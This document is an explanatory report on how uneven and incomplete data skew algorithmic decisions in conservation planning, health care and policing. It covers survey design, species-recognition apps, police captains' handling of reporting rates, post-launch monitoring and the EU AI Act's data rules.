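*Optimizing ecological surveys for conservation* (Hanson, McCune and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of planning surveys for eight imperiled plant species in one Ontario county, counting the costs of both surveys and land. Surveying places where the results could improve the choice of reserves led to reserves that were on average 58% better, by the study's measure, than those based on conventional designs, such as covering the map evenly or visiting the most uncertain sites. They were also 20% better than reserves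 chosen from existing data alone. In many cases, the conventional surveys led to worse reserves than no survey, especially when they used up much of the budget. The researchers released their method as a software package, surveyvoi.

Another option is to start with species that have small ranges. Akasaka, Kadoya and colleagues (2022), in *Narrowly distributed taxa are disproportionately informative for conservation planning*, fed 15,304 records of Japan's threatened plants into Marxan one plant at a time. The goal was to protect at least one site for 75% of 1,630 species and varieties. Reaching it took 2.2% of the records when the plants with the smallest ranges came first, 28.2% in random order, and 94.3% when the most widespread plants came first.

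Part of that advantage arises because each record of a plant recorded only once adds one plant to the total. With a more demanding goal of protecting up to 50 sites per plant, the figures were 23.2%, 39.7% and 73.8%. The researchers also knew from an extensive national survey which plants had small ranges, so the method suits an agency updating an atlas. In a region with few records, a widespread beetle seen only once looks the same as one confined to a single valley.

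The most useful missing data are sometimes about land costs rather than species. *Tradeoffs in the value of biodiversity feature and cost data* looked at 20 bird species in the Pacific Northwest and found that species data became relatively more valuable as conservation targets rose, and when the birds lived disproportionately on expensive land. Land cost data also generally improved the plans, and an agency may be able to get them from tax records without fieldwork.

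Sampling where the decision could change relies on the current model to identify those places. If the model is wrong about site C's upper limit of 55, site C won't be surveyed and nobody will discover the error. Assigning a share of the surveys at random guards against this, provided every place has some chance of selection, including those the plan has ruled out. Because the agency sets those chances, it can later apply inverse-probability weighting without estimating them. In policing, random sampling would likewise keep records coming from both areas in the urn model.

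Placing a small share of surveys at random is more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. Suppose an agency sends ten of its 100 surveys a year to random sites that the model ranks low. If 20% of those sites are excellent, the chance of finding at least one is 89%. If only 1% are, the chance is about 10%. The agency could reasonably aim most surveys at close decisions and place a fixed share at random, with a larger share where the plan relies on extrapolation.

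### Automated identification and volunteer apps

Software that identifies species from sounds or photographs makes records much easier to collect. *A digital twin for real-time biodiversity forecasting with citizen science data* describes a Finnish phone app that sends recordings to a central server, where a model identifies the birds. The app produced 15 million detections in two years, many more than expert volunteers could easily check by ear, and people who cannot tell birds apart could contribute. To counter uneven sampling, the project also used recordings at set intervals and permanent counting points. Predictions that used the app's data were more accurate on independent tests. But birds were already the best-recorded group, so the method still needs to be tested on groups with real gaps.

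The software has coverage problems of its own, because it learns from volunteers' records. In *DivShift*, Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) studied 7.3 million photographs of 7,607 plant species from the west coast of North America, all taken from iNaturalist, an app where users upload and identify photographs of wild species. Wilderness makes up about 48% of the land there but supplied only about 2% of the photographs. The researchers trained recognition models on one part of the collection and tested them on another.

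A model trained in heavily modified areas, such as towns and farmland, recognized wilderness plants better than a model trained in wilderness did. Averaged over types of land use, its accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 55.5%. It had many more training photographs, and this helped more than training on photographs from the wilderness itself. The wilderness model did better only on the rarest species, which often matter most to a conservation plan, scoring 18.1% against 10.8%. The tests also left out any species missing from a model's training photographs, so the model's accuracy on all the plants a visitor might meet in the wilderness would be lower.

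A model trained in California was 29 percentage points less accurate in British Columbia. Limiting each common species to 300 training photographs raised accuracy on rare species from 24.7% to 26.6%, but lowered it on common ones from 70.9% to 55.0%. Models trained on photographs by the most active users did better, even on photographs by occasional users. Sierra and colleagues therefore suggest discarding photographs from people with fewer than 50 observations. That may improve recognition, but a planner should keep the occasional users' confirmed records, since some places may have no others.

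Experts still have to label some recordings and photographs, and choosing which ones is a smaller version of the survey problem. Developers usually pick the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that these are also the hardest for people to label, so the most informative examples can be the most expensive. Methods that choose a mix of informative and varied examples tend to work better.

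A recognition model cannot identify a plant that nobody photographs, so apps also need to influence where people go. *Citizen science is a vital partnership for invasive alien species management* reports an experiment in which directing volunteers with species models made their recording more efficient. *A local community on a global collective intelligence platform* suggests recommending less visited areas to iNaturalist users, and warns that strict instructions may discourage people who record for pleasure. The agency can send professionals where volunteers will not go, as *Global threat status, rarity, and species distribution affect prevalence of Atlantic Forest* recommends.

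An agency can also measure the remaining bias if it has some independent data. *Assessing and correcting neighborhood socioeconomic spatial sampling biases in citizen science* combined volunteers' mosquito reports in Barcelona with catches from traps. Trap catches don't depend on whether residents own smartphones, so comparing them with the reports helps distinguish neighborhoods with few mosquitoes from those where few people report them.

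### Exploration that involves people

Catheterizing a randomly chosen patient to improve a model for others exposes that person to medical risk, possibly for no personal benefit, whereas a random survey of a hillside does little harm to the plants. The patient should be free to refuse. The hospital should also have an ethics committee review the plan, and should start with the least invasive test that could change the decision. A questionnaire or a blood test may be enough, and patients' own reports have improved one diabetes model. Another hospital may already have the records it needs, as the one in Chongqing did for the ECG researchers.

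Asking for consent can leave another gap in the data, because some people decline. Suppose a health service invites 500 randomly chosen people who seldom see a doctor, 200 agree to a test, and 20 of those tested (10%) are ill. If nothing is known about the 300 who declined, the rate among all 500 could be anything from 4% to 64%. The service can narrow that range by making the test easier to attend and by asking people who decline a few questions, but it cannot treat the volunteers as a random sample. It is also obliged to offer care to anyone found to be ill, which gives people a reason to take part.

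Random patrols are harder to justify, because residents cannot opt out individually. Sending officers to randomly chosen streets would show what they find outside the usual hot spots, but the burden of improving the data would fall on the people they stopped. In the United States, police generally need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and a gap in a database is not grounds for suspicion. An officer who only walks through a neighborhood imposes much less on residents, but also learns less about crimes that happen indoors or that victims do not report.

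For burglary and robbery, a voluntary victim survey is less intrusive and more informative than random patrols. If a police force still wants to vary its patrols to learn from the results, it should say publicly which decision they could change, limit how long the trial lasts, and restrict what officers may do. Pittsburgh's program, with its alternating patrols and light enforcement, came close to meeting these conditions. A force that cannot name a decision the results might change cannot justify the burden on residents by the value of the information.

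## Putting a corrected system into use and checking it

After an agency corrects its records and its objective, people still have to act on the results, and they may reject the correction. Even if they accept it, the way people record things may change until the correction no longer fits.

### How police officers handled reporting rates

In *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) tested whether police officers allow for unreported crime when they read crime figures. Their subjects were 182 captains in Colombia's national police, who were training for promotion in Bogotá in September 2025. Captains often command stations and assign patrols, and a quarter of this group had commanded a station just before the course. National surveys suggest that victims report about 31% of crimes in Colombia overall, 43% in Bogotá and 22% in rural areas.

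In each round, a captain saw the number of reported crimes in two fictitious neighborhoods, along with each neighborhood's reporting rate, and had a minute to decide which had more crime. One randomly chosen decision in each part of the experiment paid $5 if it was correct. The number of reports always equaled the true number of crimes times the reporting rate, so dividing reports by the rate gave the true number. For instance, 90 reports at a rate of 90% mean 100 crimes, but 60 reports at 40% mean 150.

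When the neighborhood with more reports also had more crime, the captains chose correctly 77% of the time. When it had less crime, they needed the reporting rates to choose correctly, and they were right only 41% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Accuracy in these decisions did not improve when the difference in crime was large.

The drop also appeared among captains who answered every comprehension question correctly, so misunderstanding the task explains little of it. In one round, captains could choose one fact to see besides the number of reports, and 36% chose something other than the reporting rate, such as unemployment, which had no connection with crime in the experiment. Later rounds showed only the reports and reporting rates, but accuracy did not rise. Captains did better if they already believed that real crime reports are biased. The third who trusted the reports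 most lost 48.8 points of accuracy when they had to adjust, while the third who trusted them least lost little or nothing.

For the last six decisions, the researchers randomly gave some captains a recommendation corrected for reporting rates, others an uncorrected one based on raw reports, and the rest no advice. They told the captains which kind they had. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), reports that when reporting rates mattered, the corrected recommendation was right 78% of the time and the uncorrected one 13%.

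Captains with the corrected advice could therefore have done much better by following it, but on average did no better than captains without advice. Those who had adjusted poorly in earlier rounds overrode the corrected recommendation in 69% of the decisions where reporting rates mattered, and the uncorrected one in only 18%. The captains who followed the corrected advice were mostly those who had adjusted best in earlier rounds.

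Some overrides were justified, since the corrected advice was wrong in 22% of these decisions. The experiment also had only about 60 captains in each condition, so it could have missed a modest improvement. In a real city, the reporting rate would be an estimate, like the one for Usaquén in Bogotá, which probably came from about 95 victims. A commander would have reason to distrust a correction based on so few people.

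The captains' mistakes could also reinforce themselves. In one version of the task, naming a city as having more crime raised its reporting rate by 15 points in the next round. When that city's rates were already about 30 points higher, 37% of captains named the same city six times in a row, although both cities had equal crime on average. When average reporting rates were equal, 5.5% did. A feedback loop like the one in the urn model can therefore arise from an officer's judgment, without any software.

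### Deciding when people may override

González and colleagues cite research in which judges and physicians also overrode algorithms, and the judges often made worse decisions as a result. But human discretion sometimes helps. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Replacing the managers with the algorithm lowered the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, probably because the managers knew things about the cases or the analysts that the algorithm didn't use.

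An agency can find out whether overrides help or harm its decisions by logging each one, with the reason, and checking a random sample against evidence that the system did not use. When a decision has only two options, cases where the reviewer and the system agree don't affect the comparison, so the overrides are doing harm if the evidence favors the system in most of the sampled cases.

Showing the estimated number of crimes first, with the raw count in a supporting table, might also help. The captains always saw the raw reports, which made the wrong answer easy to reach. The experiment tested neither this display nor training officers in how crimes come to be reported. The researchers suggest studying the training next.

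### Checks after launch

In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review of AI in health care, Aldosari (2026) calls for continuous monitoring after launch. For systems that screen for eye disease, this includes monitoring across demographic and clinical groups. Such groups can still hide coverage gaps. The group "women", for example, includes both women who see a doctor every year and women who never do, so the analyst should also compare people with full records and people with thin ones.

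Every score should appear with its data coverage, expressed in terms of how it could affect the decision. The captains' results suggest that people may make little use of a percentage alone. A planner would learn more from a note that a site ranks 40th but could rank anywhere from 12th to 95th, depending on how many of its plants botanists have missed. Planners could then see which decisions depend on incomplete data, but they couldn't tell from the range whether the coverage estimate itself is wrong, as when an inventory looks complete because volunteers keep revisiting the same rare plant.

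The system should also be able to answer "unknown" when an area or person has too few records for a useful score, and someone must then handle those cases. Suppose a health service has 10,000 patients and 200 places in its extra-care program, and the system marks 1,500 patients as unknown. If no staff are free to contact them, all the places go to other patients, as if the system had scored the 1,500 at zero. Reserving some places for unknown cases prevents this. Answering "unknown" helps when records are thin, but it doesn't correct a bad label. The score that predicted cost drew on nearly complete bills, so it would have seemed well supported even for patients whose need it underestimated.

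An independent sample can catch that kind of error, but finding no errors in the sample does not rule them out. Suppose nurses examine 150 patients chosen at random from the 9,800 who did not get a place, and find nobody who should have had one. If the system had wrongly passed over 2% of the 9,800, a sample of 150 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. That 2% would be 196 people, almost as many as the program has places.

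The result is weaker still for patients with thin records. If they make up a tenth of those passed over, only about 15 will be in the sample, and finding no errors among 15 people is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. The nurses should therefore examine a larger share of these patients than of the others, and use inverse-probability weighting to calculate the overall error rate. Even then, the sample will miss most rare errors, people who decline to take part, and any illness that the examination cannot detect.

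Tracking later outcomes among people or places that were not selected is easier when nearly all outcomes are already recorded, as deaths are in death registers and forest loss is in satellite images. An analyst can compare unselected patients who have full records with those who have thin records but similar scores. If 1% of those with full records and 2% of those with thin records die within a year, the scores for patients with thin records are probably too low. The comparison should exclude selected patients, because an effective program lowers their death rate.

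This check can cover every unselected patient, but it reveals a problem only after people have died. It also works poorly with police data, because crime reports miss burglaries in unpatrolled districts, just as the forecast does. A police force would need a victim survey instead.

Before launch, the agency should write down which results will trigger a revision, who will order it, and what will replace the system in the meantime. Once staff depend on a system, they can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. The trigger also has to allow for chance. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound system has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Requiring two bad months in a row reduces this to less than 3%, but it delays the response to a real fault by at least a month. A trigger can't respond to something that nobody measures, so the agency should sometimes use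 the independent sample to check for things the objective leaves out.

### Who decides what the system counts

Some researchers regard uneven data as a question of power as well as statistics, because whoever chooses the data and the objective decides whose interests count. *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms for high seas conservation*, by Chapman, Oestreich and colleagues, makes this argument about the high seas, the roughly two-thirds of the ocean beyond national boundaries. Planners have tried to protect species there while limiting losses to high-seas fishing, an objective that is convenient because global fishing data exist. But those data mostly represent a small number of companies from a few powerful countries. Fish also move between the high seas and coastal waters, so a plan affects poorer countries that have no high-seas fleet, even if its objective ignores them.

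Changing the objective may not be enough. A planner could maximize the supply of fish to coastal waters, but the extra catch might only make exports cheaper for middle-class consumers, mainly in North America and Asia. More surveys may not help either. According to Chapman and colleagues, Indigenous and local knowledge about the high seas is hard to put into the formats that planning programs use, even though it is not scarce.

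They do not want planners to avoid these programs. They recommend involving the affected communities in setting objectives, as the proposed version of CAPTAIN with human feedback would, and including local knowledge only with consent. They also suggest comparing many near-optimal plans and choosing among them for fairness. This comparison looks the easiest to adopt, since quite different sets of sites often score about the same. But all the plans will have scored well on the same records, so choosing among them is unlikely to help a place missing from the data.

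Consulting people does not guarantee that they will influence decisions. Some Arctic states included Indigenous representatives in their delegations to talks on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, and the resulting agreement set up a research program that includes Indigenous knowledge. When the paper appeared, it was still unclear how much that knowledge affected decisions.

*Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that CAPTAIN uses. The designers of such a system choose its reward, what it can observe and what it can do. In the paper's fishery example, the system observes the size of one fish stock and sets a catch quota, and its reward is the harvest. It cannot close part of the sea for a season, because it can only set the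 quota. It also cannot respond to the decline of another species, however well biologists have surveyed that species, because it observes only the one stock.

Chapman and colleagues also ask who would be responsible if the stock collapsed. A developer sued for negligence might argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would learn. They recommend open software, documentation of how developers trained the system, and clear legal responsibility.

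Chapman's later work examines the wealth and colonial history behind the gaps in species records. *Unpacking social equity from biodiversity data*, an article from NCEAS, the US ecology center where she worked, reports her team's view that the solution will take "more than technocratic fixes." In *Beyond spatial bias*, Faxon and Chapman (2025) likewise want conservation scientists to consider these causes. A planner can sometimes correct for a gap without knowing its history, but the history helps predict whether the gap will last. The NCEAS article notes that the areas most affected by extractive industries are sometimes the most studied. If a mining company pays for the surveys, the records may stop when the mine closes.

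One reply to these critics is that officials who work without algorithms use the same records. A committee drawing reserves by hand on a map of known species can also overlook an unsurveyed valley, and the Colombian captains misread crime reports without using software. Chapman and colleagues accept part of this reply, granting in their 2022 paper that human decisions could raise similar problems.

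The reply is a good reason not to expect that dropping the software alone will make decisions fairer, but it does not settle who should choose the objective. A committee can consider something a fisher tells it that appears in no data set, which an optimizer cannot do because it uses only its inputs. But anyone can read and challenge a published objective, which is harder to do with a committee's unspoken preferences.

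### Rules on representative data and crime prediction

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to train and test systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for biases and identify gaps in the data. Article 72 requires them to monitor the system after launch.

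As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products, such as medical devices, it is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The amendment explains that technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

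Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. An independent guide to the amendment, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so it does not generally cover forecasts for places. However, Akpinar and colleagues found that unequal reporting can skew such forecasts, so that too many patrols go to some districts and too few to others.

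The amendment also makes it easier to check coverage by comparing recording rates between ethnic groups. This comparison requires data on ethnicity, which EU law restricts. Developers of high-risk systems could already process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

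Representative data would not have fixed the health examples. A data set can include every ethnic group in proportion to its share of the population and still count one group's untested members as healthy. The Act's rules on human oversight are also a poor match for what happened in Colombia. Article 14 warns against relying too much on a system and requires that people be able to override it, but the captains overrode good advice. Conservation planning is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not apply to a program like CAPTAIN.

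The STANDING Together recommendations for health data are more specific, but they are voluntary. An international group of researchers published them in December 2024, with 29 items for people who compile or use data sets. Compilers should state which groups the data include, who is missing and why, and what biases they know of or suspect. Users should check how well a system works for groups at risk of harm and report its limitations. A developer who reads that a data set has no uninsured patients can avoid using it for a program meant to include them, but will still lack those patients' records. People may also ignore such notes, just as more than a third of the captains chose not to look at the reporting rate.

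Documentation is also a problem for wildlife data. Gonzalez, August and colleagues (2026), in *From data to decisions*, propose a standards framework for biodiversity monitoring because current data are fragmented, uneven in quality and seldom comparable between places or times. Even without such a framework, an agency can publish each plan with a map of the cells it treated as unknown and a list of the species it left out.
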